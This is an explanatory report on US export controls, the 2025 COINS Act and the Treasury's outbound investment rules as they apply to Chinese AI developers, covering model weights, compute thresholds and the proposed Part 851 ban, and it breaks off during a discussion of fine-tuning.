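# Proposed US legislation on outbound investment and AI model weights: scope, rationale and critiques

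## How US law controls goods, software, services and money that go abroad

Congress and the executive branch have spent several years trying to keep American resources from strengthening artificial intelligence (AI) in China and other rival states. Their efforts cover outbound investment, meaning money that Americans put into companies or projects abroad, and AI models, especially their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Congress passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (the COINS Act) in December 2025, and the Treasury is now writing the detailed rules. Congress has not enacted a comparable law on AI models. Government action on models so far consists of proposed bills, a regulation that the Trump administration declined to enforce, and an order that the Commerce Department sent to a single company in June 2026.

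All of these measures build on, or are meant to get around, older laws that Congress wrote mainly for physical goods.

### Weights, access and rented chips

An AI model is stored as a file containing a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model gives good answers, and the finished list is most of what a developer gets for the money it spends. Anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model without permission, copy it, or train it further, for instance to stop it refusing requests. The developer cannot recall the file. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (open-weight models), while others keep the file and sell only the use of the model (closed-weight models).

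People who use a closed-weight model do not receive its weights, which stay on the developer's servers. They send a request over the internet, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs communicate with each other. The servers run the model and send back the answer. The developer can log what a customer does or cut the customer off. However, the customer keeps the outputs, and a competitor with enough of them can train its own model to imitate the original, a technique called distillation.

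A cloud customer rents processors in somebody else's data centre and runs its own software on them, which may include training a new model from scratch. A firm in Shanghai can do this with American chips in a third country, without any hardware crossing a border on its account. This gap in the controls matters because there are few alternatives to American suppliers. American firms accounted for 96 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, and Nvidia alone for 67 per cent, according to Stanford figures cited in *Beyond Chips*, a paper from the policy institute American Action Forum.

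Export law controls the transfer of things. Handing over model weights looks like such a transfer, even though weights are digital, while answering queries and renting out chips look like services.

### From statute to licence

The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). One motive for the act was to give the export rules a permanent basis, because they had come to rest on emergency powers, as the law firm Akin Gump explains in *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*. Another was worry about critical technology reaching China. The act covers dual-use items, which have both civilian and military applications; the State Department controls most weapons. An "item" is a commodity, software or technology, according to the wording in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Export Control Reform* (2019), and "technology" includes intangible information necessary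 to develop, produce or use an item.

Under ECRA the Commerce Department issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. A company that wants to send something abroad first checks whether the item is "subject to the EAR". According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations cover nearly everything located in the United States and every item of US origin, wherever it is. They also cover foreign-made goods with more than a set share of controlled American content (25 per cent by value for most destinations, 10 per cent for the most heavily sanctioned) and some items that foreign plants make using American technology or equipment.

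The company then looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where every entry carries a classification number. An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list gets the label EAR99 and usually needs no licence. Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on the destination, the recipient and the use. If the company needs a licence, it applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy before granting or refusing it.

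Far more exports are subject to the EAR than need a licence. The Congressional Research Service reported in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022) that about 18 per cent of the $124.6 billion in US exports to China in 2020 involved technology on the control list, and that BIS required licences for only 2.1 per cent of that portion, or $478 million. These figures predate the chip controls that began in October 2022, so they are weak evidence of how freely advanced processors can be exported today.

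ECRA also requires officials to use controls only after full consideration of the effect on the US economy. The act's statement of policy acknowledges that unilateral controls are generally less effective on items widely available from foreign sources. This is directly relevant to model weights, because a developer in any country can publish them.

### What counts as an export

Suppose a file of controlled technology is on a server in California. Emailing it to a firm in Singapore is an export, a term that covers any shipment or transmission out of the United States. If the firm forwards the file to Vietnam, that is a reexport, and US rules still apply. If the firm gives the file to someone else in Singapore or puts it to a new use there, that is an in-country transfer, which means a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country.

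Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a deemed export, to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A green-card holder is not a foreign person for this purpose, but an engineer on a temporary work visa is, and the release can happen through a conversation or a look at a screen. The rule could therefore affect daily work at an AI company with international staff. BIS has mostly granted these licences. The Congressional Research Service counted three refusals among 482 licences for the release of controlled technology and know-how to Chinese nationals in 2020.

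Weights fit these definitions awkwardly. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the form of a program that machines run and people cannot easily read. People cannot read weights the way programmers read source code, but anyone who has the weights can modify the model, which is one of the main uses of source code. In January 2025, the Commerce Department wrote a rule that put the weights of certain closed models on the control list as technology. The Trump administration does not enforce that rule. BIS planned to rescind it formally by the end of the 2026 fiscal year, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, but the text was still in the regulations in August 2026.

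Storing a file, such as model weights, in a foreign cloud or sending it abroad is not an export if the file is end-to-end encrypted to a federal standard and nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. However, handing over the password or key needs permission if the sender knows that this will release the contents to someone who would have needed a licence.

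The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the Entity List, which names people, companies and addresses that officials reasonably believe to be involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or at significant risk of becoming involved. Exporters need a licence to send a listed party the items specified in its entry. BIS can still approve sales to listed parties. Between November 2020 and April 2021, it approved 113 licences, worth $61.4 billion, for sales to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, which was already on the list.

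An is-informed letter applies to the seller. ECRA allows the Commerce Department to tell a person "individually by specific notice" that exports require a licence. BIS writes privately to one company and names the exports covered, and the requirement binds that company without any public rulemaking. The department used such a letter in June 2026 against two models made by the AI developer Anthropic.

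### The exclusion for published material

Unclassified technology or software is no longer subject to the EAR once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations. Posting it on an open website is enough. The results of fundamental research have a similar exemption. Neither exemption depends on how capable or dangerous the material is.

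Oddly, a developer may need a licence to email controlled AI model weights to one customer abroad but does not need one to upload the same file for anyone in the world to download, because making the file public removes it from the scope of the rules.

The exclusion is a regulation, however, and the Commerce Department has made exceptions to it. Some encryption software stays under control even after publication, as do files that can be loaded directly into a machine tool or 3D printer to make a firearm. The department could presumably try to make a similar exception for weights. But ECRA bars controls on anything protected by section 203(b) of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, including information and informational materials. It is an open question whether a file of several hundred billion numbers counts as "informational material".

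### Access without transfer

Remote use of software is harder to classify. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that using cloud software from abroad is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Companies have relied on those opinions since. Under that interpretation, a foreign customer who queries a model through an API has not received an item.

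The June 2026 order to Anthropic instead treated giving someone access to a model as itself a release that the law controls. Mayer Brown regards this as new, and points to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend ECRA to remote use of controlled items. It is reasonable to infer from the bill that BIS does not already have this power, but the inference is not conclusive, because legislators also write bills to settle doubts about powers an agency may already hold.

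### Why money falls outside

An investor who wires $50 million to a Chinese AI company has sent no commodity, software or technology for the export rules to control. ECRA does cover some activities of US persons (citizens, permanent residents, US-organised entities and anyone in the United States) even where no item moves. But the list of those activities, in govinfo's *Authority of the President*, is short and military: nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, plants for chemical-weapon precursors, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. Ordinary investment in a technology company is not on it. ECRA applies to transfers of controlled technology regardless of the deal they are part of, so if the same investor also hands over controlled designs in a joint venture, the designs need a licence but the $50 million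 does not.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign investment in the country, not American investment abroad. It chiefly examines mergers and acquisitions that could give a foreigner control of an American business. When Congress expanded its authority in 2018, early proposals would also have covered some outbound deals. Legislators dropped those provisions because of business pressure and other policy considerations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), and reformed export controls instead. Export controls could stop a chip design from going to a Chinese company, but they could not stop American capital or the managerial help and contacts that often come with it.

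President Biden filled part of the gap in August 2023 without new legislation. He used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat block or regulate a wide range of transactions. His Executive Order 14105 described advances by countries of concern in sensitive technologies as an "unusual and extraordinary threat", which IEEPA requires for such an emergency, and directed the Treasury to set up a programme to regulate outbound investment.

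The programme took effect on 2 January 2025. It bans some American investments in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and requires investors to notify the Treasury of others. Investors must work out for themselves which category a deal belongs in, because the Treasury does not review each deal as CFIUS does. The Treasury can unwind a prohibited deal afterwards. The programme initially rested on an executive order, which any president could revoke. The COINS Act then gave it a basis in statute for seven years.

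### How such bills become law

Few of these measures pass on their own, because floor time is scarce in both chambers. A sponsor's best chance is usually to attach the measure to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, as Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. ECRA became law as part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2019, and the COINS Act as part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026.

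The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) reported its version of the current defense authorization bill on 16 June 2026, the House passed its own on 22 July, and negotiators released a merged text on 8 December. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) covers more than defense, with nine divisions that include one on forests and another on water projects. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill runs to more than 4,000 pages, includes three chip-related measures, and could get a House vote the week the merged text was released.

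A few people decide whether a measure gets into a bill. The move to add the three export-control measures to the bill was public by mid-July, when *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) covered China's response. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last legislator whose consent was needed, did not agree until 3 December. A chairman can keep a popular bill out by withholding consent, without voting against it.

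Across investment and AI models, legislators and officials have tried to control five different things:

| What the measure controls | Main measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | COINS Act of 2025 | Law since December 2025; the Treasury proposed new detailed rules in October 2026 |
| Model weights | Commerce Department rule of January 2025 on closed-weight models | Not enforced; BIS planned to rescind it |
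| Rented computing | Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House; not law |
| Access to a model | Commerce Department order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Withdrawn |
| A model's outputs | Bills to punish distillation | Not law |

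## The COINS Act of 2025 and the programme it put into law

Capital is the only one of the five things in that table that Congress has regulated by statute, which took just over four and a half years. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican who worked on the Senate bills from the start, called the effort "a marathon" in remarks that Capitol Releases reproduced. The first bill would have set up a federal board to review a wide range of American business abroad. Its sponsors then cut it back to a duty to report investments, but the final law lets the government ban some of them.

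### From a review board to a duty to report

Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat, introduced the National Critical Capabilities Defense Act on 26 May 2021 with Cornyn and four other senators. The bill would require reviews of US investment abroad, as its official title states (U.S. Congress, *To require reviews of United States investment in foreign countries*, 2021). Several agencies would conduct the reviews jointly, much as CFIUS screens foreign investment at home, and investors would have to notify them, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *As US-China Rivalry Intensifies, Congress Pushes to Further Decouple*. A revised draft of June 2022 also gave the government power to block deals, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Lawmakers Continue Push for Review of Outbound Investments*.

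Critics objected mainly to the scope of the bill, which left the new committee to define a "national critical capability" and told it to consider 11 industries. *The America COMPETES Act's Outbound Investment Review Framework*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, cited a Rhodium Group estimate that 45 per cent of US direct investment deals in China between 2000 and 2019 could have come under review. The estimate does not show how many of those deals the committee would have blocked. Still, power to review nearly half of all such deals would have been a very large step for a country that had never screened outbound investment, and the bill did not pass.

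Cornyn and Casey returned in 2023 with a much narrower proposal, an amendment to the Senate's defence bill. It required American investors to tell the Treasury within two weeks about stakes in sensitive technologies in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but did not block any investments. Casey argued that the government first had to learn how much critical technology was leaving the country along with the money, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate mostly unified on China provisions despite NDAA fights*. The Senate adopted the amendment by 91 votes to 6 on 25 July 2023, according to *Insight into the Senate's Outbound Investment Mechanism*, an analysis by the Washington research centre CSIS. One of the six opponents, Thom Tillis, had cosponsored the far broader bill of 2021. Negotiators nevertheless left the amendment out of the final defence act (Congressional Research Service,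 2024).

President Biden signed Executive Order 14105 fifteen days after the Senate vote. Unlike the amendment, the order called for bans as well as reports, but it covered only China (with Hong Kong and Macau). The Treasury asked for comments the same day and received 60 letters. It published a full draft in June 2024 and the final rule on 28 October 2024.

U.S. Treasury officials explained their concern about American investment in China in the preamble to that rule, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*. China has plenty of its own money, but American investors often also bring "intangible benefits": prestige, management advice, introductions to talent and customers, and easier access to further funding. The argument for the programme therefore does not depend on China being short of capital, although much of the opposition in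 Congress assumed that it did.

### Whole sectors or named companies

Two House committees, both with Republican chairmen, produced rival bills in 2023, and each committee approved its own unanimously.

The Foreign Affairs Committee's bill came from its chairman, Michael McCaul, and its senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks. It built on Biden's order and added Russia, Iran and North Korea (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *McCaul, Meeks Introduce Bill to Restrict Outbound Investment*, 2023). It would have banned or required notice of investments in whole technology sectors, whichever company received the money. The Financial Services Committee preferred a bill by Andy Barr of Kentucky that would have imposed full blocking sanctions on Chinese defence and surveillance companies. Blocking sanctions freeze a company's property under US jurisdiction and forbid Americans to deal with the company, so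 they stop sales and purchases as well as investment.

In November 2023, Patrick McHenry, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, and six of his subcommittee chairmen argued for sanctioning companies in a letter (House Financial Services Committee, 2023). They wrote that China does not need American money. It is the world's largest exporter of capital, foreign direct investment in China had just turned negative for the first time on record, and American venture capital there was at a ten-year low. They argued that an investment ban would therefore do Beijing little harm, whereas sanctions would take away revenue and technology. They cited the Treasury's warning that Barr's bill could have "catastrophic" consequences for China as evidence that the bill would work. They also wanted Americans to keep their board seats at Chinese technology companies, where they could exert influence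 and gather information.

Sanctions are also easier to follow, because an investor can look up a name on a list, while a rule about "AI systems" requires a judgement about what a company does. Barr called sector rules an "ambiguous yellow light" for industry at a hearing covered in Chief Investment Officer's *Sanctions Experts Tell Congress Chinese Investment Restrictions Should Be More Specific*.

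McCaul's side answered at a January 2024 hearing, recorded in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Examining the Flow of U.S. Money into China's Military Might* (2024). Matthew Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser under President Trump, testified that the line between commercial and military companies in China means little. Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion" exists to move civilian technology into military programmes, and a 2017 law obliges every organisation to help the intelligence services. Companies placed on an American list can hide behind shell companies and subsidiaries. McCaul added that he and Meeks had asked the Treasury to decide whether to sanction Hikvision, a maker of surveillance cameras, and that it had decided not to.

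Peter Harrell, a former economic official in the Biden White House, gave the most concrete example, the Chinese facial-recognition company SenseTime. Americans were investing in it as early as 2017, but according to Harrell, the US government understood only in 2019 that the company was taking part in surveillance in Xinjiang. A list of named companies could not have stopped the early investments because the government did not yet know that SenseTime should be on it.

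This is hard to answer because an American backer's advice and contacts are likely to matter most in early investment. The letter's figures on capital help in estimating how much money China would lose, but they are of little use in judging those other benefits. McHenry and his colleagues replied that export controls already prohibit the transfer of know-how, but that applies only to controlled technology, which doesn't include an introduction to a customer or advice on hiring. They also gave no example of an American director who had changed what a Chinese company did. Harrell thought such influence had failed under Xi Jinping because the state ultimately tells companies in strategic sectors what to do.

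The company-sanctions side had the stronger argument about severity, because a sector ban on new investment leaves a military supplier free to keep selling to American customers and to raise money elsewhere. Congress could in principle have adopted both methods, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told the two sides to find a compromise by the end of March 2024. Reason's *Both Parties Agree* reported during the talks that McHenry had already kept the Senate's notification measure out of one defence bill. American Compass' *If Republicans are serious about confronting China*, from a conservative think tank that favoured sector rules, complained that only one side of the negotiation wanted a result.

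### Failure in December 2024, passage in December 2025

By late 2024 Johnson and Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, both backed a text that would largely write Biden's order into law. This time the Democrats' House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, stopped negotiators from attaching it to the defence bill, according to Semafor's *US Congress drops China investment curbs from defense bill* (2024). Congressional leaders then put it into the year-end spending package, already under the name Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, as Axios (2024) reported on 18 December.

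Elon Musk and President-elect Trump attacked the package, and within days Republican leaders replaced the bill of more than 1,500 pages with one of about 100 (Ma, 2024, *The spending bill that averted a shutdown shrank*). The shorter bill left out the investment measure. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, suggested that Musk had wanted the measure removed to protect Tesla, whose Shanghai plant made about half of the company's cars. Her letter documents Musk's business interests in China but offers no direct evidence of that motive (Office of Rosa DeLauro, 2024, *DeLauro in Letter to Congressional Leadership*). More than nine-tenths of the bill was cut at the same time, so the removal of this one measure does not need a special explanation.

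Cornyn tried again in 2025 with the FIGHT China Act, which the Senate put into its version of the defence bill. McHenry had left Congress by then, and Barr, who wrote the rival sanctions bill, introduced the matching text in the House. Barr still described the measure as "in flux" during the final negotiations (Daily Caller News Foundation, *Congress Could Hand Beijing A Win As China Investment Crackdown Falters*). Negotiators included it in the merged defence bill they released on 7 December. The House passed the bill on 10 December (Yang, 2025, *US–China Competition Underscores House-Approved NDAA*), and President Trump signed it on 18 December (DLA Piper, 2025, *US Congress finalizes 2026 NDAA*).

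The COINS Act (U.S. Congress, *Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security*, 2025) contains both approaches. One part regulates investment according to the technology involved, as McCaul and Meeks had wanted. Another allows the President to act against named Chinese companies that knowingly carry on significant operations in defence or surveillance technology. The Act also requires regular reports on whether Chinese companies on various government blacklists qualify for investment restrictions.

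The sanctions are much weaker than those in Barr's original bill. The President may forbid Americans to invest in a listed company or to buy significant amounts of its shares or debt, but this part of the Act gives no power to freeze its property or stop its trade. Supporters of company sanctions therefore got their named targets, but not the loss of revenue that McHenry gave in his letter as the reason for preferring sanctions. The power is also optional, so McCaul's complaint about Hikvision, that a government need not sanction a company if it does not want to, applies here too. The law firm Covington noted in an alert on the bill that these provisions largely repeat powers the President already had.

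Congress gave its reasons in a short "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no legal force. It refers to "countless known and unknown entities" in countries of concern whose dual-use technologies help an adversary's military modernisation, surveillance and human rights abuses. Congress concluded that it had to restrict some American investment to prevent harm to national security and foreign policy, and urged the President to stop these countries from exploiting American capital. The reference to unknown entities reflects the argument for restricting whole sectors, since officials cannot list a company they do not know about. The statement gives no figures on how much American money has reached such companies or what effect it had. The American venture firm Benchmark's investment in the AI company Manus had raised that question earlier in 2025.

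### How an investor applies Part 850

The Treasury's existing regulations, known as Part 850, remain in force until new ones replace them. U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) sets out several questions for investors to work through.

The rules apply to every US person, including the London branch of an American bank and a French citizen working in New York. A foreign subsidiary is not itself a US person, but its American parent must report the subsidiary's notifiable deals and take all reasonable steps to prevent prohibited ones. A company counts as the parent if it holds more than half of the subsidiary's votes or of the voting power on its board. A fund's general partner or investment adviser also counts as its parent. An American executive at a foreign fund may not approve a deal that would be prohibited for a US person, but can step aside and let colleagues decide.

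The programme covers purchases of shares and of instruments that can later become shares. It does not cover an ordinary loan unless the loan gives the lender a share of profits, a right to appoint directors or something similar. Building or buying operations in China is covered if the investor knows or plans that the result will be a company doing the listed kinds of work. Joint ventures with Chinese partners are covered wherever they are located. A stake in a foreign investment fund can also be covered if the investor knows the fund is likely to put money into Chinese chips, quantum technology or AI, and the fund then does so.

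A covered foreign person is, in the simplest case, a Chinese company that does one of the listed activities. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters, main place of business or legal home is in China, or if Chinese persons or the Chinese state own at least half of it. The rules also cover some companies outside China. For example, a Singapore company that gets 60 per cent of its revenue through a stake in a Shanghai chip designer is covered, because that share is more than half. The same test applies to net income, capital spending and operating costs.

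The rules mostly depend on what the investor knows, which includes anything it had reason to know. The Treasury looks at whether the investor made a reasonable and diligent inquiry: what questions it asked, what contractual assurances it sought, and whether it ignored evasive answers. Such inquiries can be difficult in China. Pottinger told the House hearing that Beijing was shutting down or pressuring the research and due-diligence firms that foreign investors would normally hire.

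The largest exemption is for publicly traded securities. An American may buy shares in a Chinese AI company on the Hong Kong exchange if the purchase brings no more than the usual rights of a minority shareholder. Investments through American mutual funds and index funds are exempt on the same condition. A passive stake in a private fund is exempt if the investor commits no more than $2 million or has a binding promise that its money will not go into a covered deal. Other exemptions cover buying out all the Chinese owners of a company, honouring commitments made before 2 January 2025, and receiving shares as pay. The Treasury can also exempt a deal in the national interest.

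The remaining deals are either prohibited or notifiable, depending on the company's work. For example, investing in a factory that makes logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below is prohibited, while investing in one that makes older, simpler chips is generally notifiable. A notifiable deal becomes prohibited if the company is on the Entity List or certain other blacklists, so even Biden's programme partly targeted specific companies.

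An investor must report a notifiable deal within 30 days of completing it, and may get only an automatic receipt in response. Breaking the rules can lead to a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the deal or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. *Congress Enacts Changes to Outbound Investment Security Program* (2025), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, put the fixed sum at $377,700. A fund that made a prohibited investment of $10 million could therefore owe $20 million and also have to sell its stake. Wilful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

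### The tests for AI

Part 850 covers an AI developer if its systems meet either of two tests, one based on what the systems are for and the other on how much computing went into training them.

An investment is prohibited if the company develops an AI system exclusively for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, or intends the system for any of those uses. The investment is notifiable if the system is designed for one of those uses among others, but the company does not intend it to be used that way. It is also notifiable if the company intends the system for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a computer system) or the control of robots.

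The computing test counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. An investment in the developer is notifiable above 10^23 operations and prohibited above 10^25. For a model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the prohibition begins at 10^24.

Engineers commonly estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, mostly its weights, and tokens are the word fragments it reads in training. For each token, a parameter is used in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct the model, for a total of about six.

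| Model | Parameters in use | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Result under Part 850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | Below both thresholds |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | about 3.3 × 10^24 | Notifiable |
| A very large model | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | about 3.8 × 10^25 | Prohibited |

These results assume a Chinese developer and ignore end use and blacklists. The small model, for instance, would still make an investment notifiable if its developer intended it to control robots. It would also exceed the 10^23 threshold if it were trained on 2.4 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion.

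DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows the main weakness of a compute threshold. It was one of the strongest open-weight models of its time, yet its training used only about a third of the computing that would trigger the ban. One reason is that the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. A conventional model of the same total size, trained on the same number of tokens, would have needed about 6 × 10^25 operations, six times the limit. DeepSeek's engineers had good commercial reasons to use less computing, but this design also kept any American investors in the company on the permitted side of the threshold.

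As training methods improve, developers can get more capability from the same amount of compute, so a threshold that covered only the leading models in one year can miss equally capable ones later. The rule requires the Treasury to reassess the thresholds periodically but does not specify how to count compute. Its formula describes a single training run and leaves open whether to include abandoned runs, later rounds of reinforcement learning, or the compute another model used to generate the training data. It is also unclear how the test applies to a start-up raising money for a large training run it has not yet begun, a stage at which venture investors commonly invest.

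Even so, compute is easier for an investor to verify than intended use. A company can describe a surveillance product as a retail tool, and an investor has little means of disproving it. But an investor can ask in a contract how much computing the company has used, and check the answer roughly against its spending on chips. The biological threshold also reflects some judgement about danger, since a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would put its developer in the prohibited category if the data were mostly protein or DNA sequences.

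### What the Act changes

The Act leaves the technical thresholds to the Treasury. Its own changes mostly concern the reach of the programme and its legal footing.

| | Part 850 | COINS Act |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | China, with Hong Kong and Macau | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro |
| Technologies | Semiconductors, quantum technology, AI | The same, plus high-performance computing and hypersonic systems |
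| Companies outside those countries | 50 per cent ownership, or more than half of revenue, income or spending tied to covered companies | 50 per cent ownership, or "direction or control" |
| Advice to investors | General published answers | Non-binding feedback on particular deals; an optional public database of covered companies |
| Legal basis | Executive order under emergency powers | Statute, expiring on 18 December 2032 |

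Going from one country to six makes little practical difference because sanctions already bar Americans from most investment in the other five. Latham & Watkins called the change largely symbolic. The new technologies also add less than they seem to, because Part 850 already prohibits investment in companies that build the most powerful supercomputers. Hypersonic systems, which include missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound, are a real addition.

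The control test could matter more. Covington gives the example of a chip manufacturer in which a Chinese company owns 15 per cent and has a board seat. The manufacturer is not normally a covered foreign person under Part 850, but the Act requires an American investor to ask whether the manufacturer is "subject to the direction or control" of its Chinese shareholder. The definitions in *50 U.S.C. § 4589* do not explain that phrase. However, the Act drops the test based on revenue and spending, so the Singapore company in the earlier example would no longer be covered merely because most of its revenue came from Shanghai.

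Most of the new exceptions are for financial services such as payments, custody, credit ratings and research. Covington points out that these were generally outside the rules anyway, because a bank that processes a payment does not acquire a stake. Underwriting was covered, because a bank that helps a company sell shares may briefly own some of them, and Part 850 treats that as an investment. The Treasury considered and rejected an exception for underwriting, but Congress has now written one into law. Publicly traded shares remain exempt, although Pottinger had urged Congress to bring them under the rules. The Congressional Research Service has asked whether the exceptions for passive investment might still allow American money to support Chinese dual-use technology.

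The most useful change for investors may be the right to ask the Treasury whether a deal is covered. Covington's lawyers wrote that getting an answer to that question had been their clients' greatest difficulty in the programme's first 11 months. The feedback will not bind the Treasury, but it should settle many ordinary cases.

The Act also lets the executive branch decide whether to prohibit deals. Under U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521* (2025), the Treasury "shall" issue rules requiring investors to report covered deals, but it "may" prohibit them. A future administration could therefore lift every ban through the normal process for changing regulations and still comply with the statute, as long as it kept collecting reports. That minimum, reporting without bans, is close to what Cornyn and Casey proposed in 2023.

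The Act keeps civil penalties at the same level as before and puts the burden of proof on the Treasury. It does not mention criminal penalties for breaking the sector rules, and Latham & Watkins considers it uncertain whether these will survive once new regulations replace those issued under emergency powers. Congress authorised $150 million a year for the first two fiscal years, but later spending bills must still provide the money.

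The Treasury has until 13 March 2027, 450 days from enactment, to issue the reporting rules. Its October 2026 proposal would also use the optional power to ban investment in Chinese AI developers.

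## The Treasury's October 2026 proposal to ban investment in Chinese AI developers

On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed new outbound investment rules, Part 851, to replace Part 850. The biggest change for AI is that Americans could no longer invest in any Chinese company that develops an AI system, with some exceptions such as publicly traded shares. The current rules permit some of these deals, require others to be reported and prohibit the rest.

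The COINS Act makes only the reports compulsory, so the ban is a choice by the current Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

The Treasury set 7 December 2026 as the deadline for comments and has until 13 March 2027 to issue the final rule. The March deadline is 142 days after the proposal, slightly longer than it took to finish Part 850 in 2024. Part 850 stays in force in the meantime, and the new rules would not be retroactive, according to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions*.

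Lawyers disagree about how much the proposal changes. Wiley calls the changes to the covered technologies and countries "modest", while WilmerHale titled its alert *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). "Modest" is a fair description of the changes to how the rules work, since investors would still report some deals, stay out of others and work out for themselves which deals fall into each group, but "major" better describes the changes for AI.

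### A ban without thresholds

Part 850's rules on investing in a Chinese AI company depend on what the company's systems are for and how much computing went into training them. Part 851 would drop both tests and prohibit investment in a covered company that develops any "super intelligence system". *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026) explains that investors could no longer make an AI deal and simply report it.

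President Trump renamed AI "super intelligence" in an executive order of 29 September 2026, and the Treasury adopted the term. The name is misleading because researchers usually use "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than people, while a spam filter that uses AI would count as a super intelligence system.

The three models from the earlier compute example show the effect, again assuming a Chinese developer and no military, surveillance or other listed use:

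| Model | Estimated training operations | Investment in the developer under Part 850 | Under Part 851 as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 8.4 × 10^22 | Not covered | Prohibited |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 3.3 × 10^24 | Notifiable | Prohibited |
| A very large model | about 3.8 × 10^25 | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The result would be the same even if the small model were a thousand times smaller, so DeepSeek's efficient design would no longer matter legally. Investors would also no longer have to work out whether abandoned training runs count towards the total.

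The ban would deprive the Treasury of some information. In the programme's first 21 months, the Treasury received about 100 notifications of chip and AI investments from venture capital firms, asset managers, banks and individuals, according to the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). These notifications cover lawful deals, so a ban would end the AI notifications. Senator Casey's 2023 amendment was meant to gather this kind of information. Under Part 851, officials would have to learn about any remaining private AI deals mainly from investigations and from investors who report their own violations.

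### What counts as a "super intelligence system"

The proposed definition includes "anything that runs on a model", according to the research firm Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*, which gives agent software, humanoid and industrial robots, autonomous vehicles and drones as examples. The Treasury's 2024 draft of Part 850 already treated software, hardware or a tool as an AI system if it "operates in whole or in part using AI", as the law firm Paul, Weiss noted. But the tests for end use and computing then excluded most of those systems. Without these tests, the proposal's coverage depends almost entirely on the definition.

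The proposal most clearly covers agent software, meaning programs that use a model to plan and carry out tasks, such as comparing suppliers and placing an order. Americans could not invest in a Shanghai start-up that makes such software, even if it rents access to another company's model and writes only the software around it, because its product would still run on a model.

A warehouse robot that recognises parcels with a trained model would probably count too, which would put its manufacturer in the proposal's prohibited category. Part 850 requires notification if a developer intends its AI system for the control of robots but, as Rhodium Group points out, never defined that phrase. A robot that follows a painted line using fixed instructions presumably would not count, since it doesn't run on a model. A logistics company also would not become an AI developer merely by buying robots.

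A company in Chengdu might train a small translation model for tourists, using fewer than 10^23 operations and with no military or surveillance customers in mind. An American can invest in such a company today without telling the Treasury, but Part 851 would make that investment illegal.

Whether the ban would cover a firm that only fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model is harder to determine, because fine-tuning starts from a finished model and usually needs far less computing than the original training. The answer depends on the meaning of "develop". In Part 850, the word covers work before mass production, including design and substantive modification, and the US Treasury says the proposal keeps certain existing definitions. If it keeps this one, training an open model on hospital records until it can draft diagnoses would very likely be development, while changing the model's name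 and greeting would not. A firm that builds a product around the model would probably still be covered, because the product is itself a system that runs on a model.

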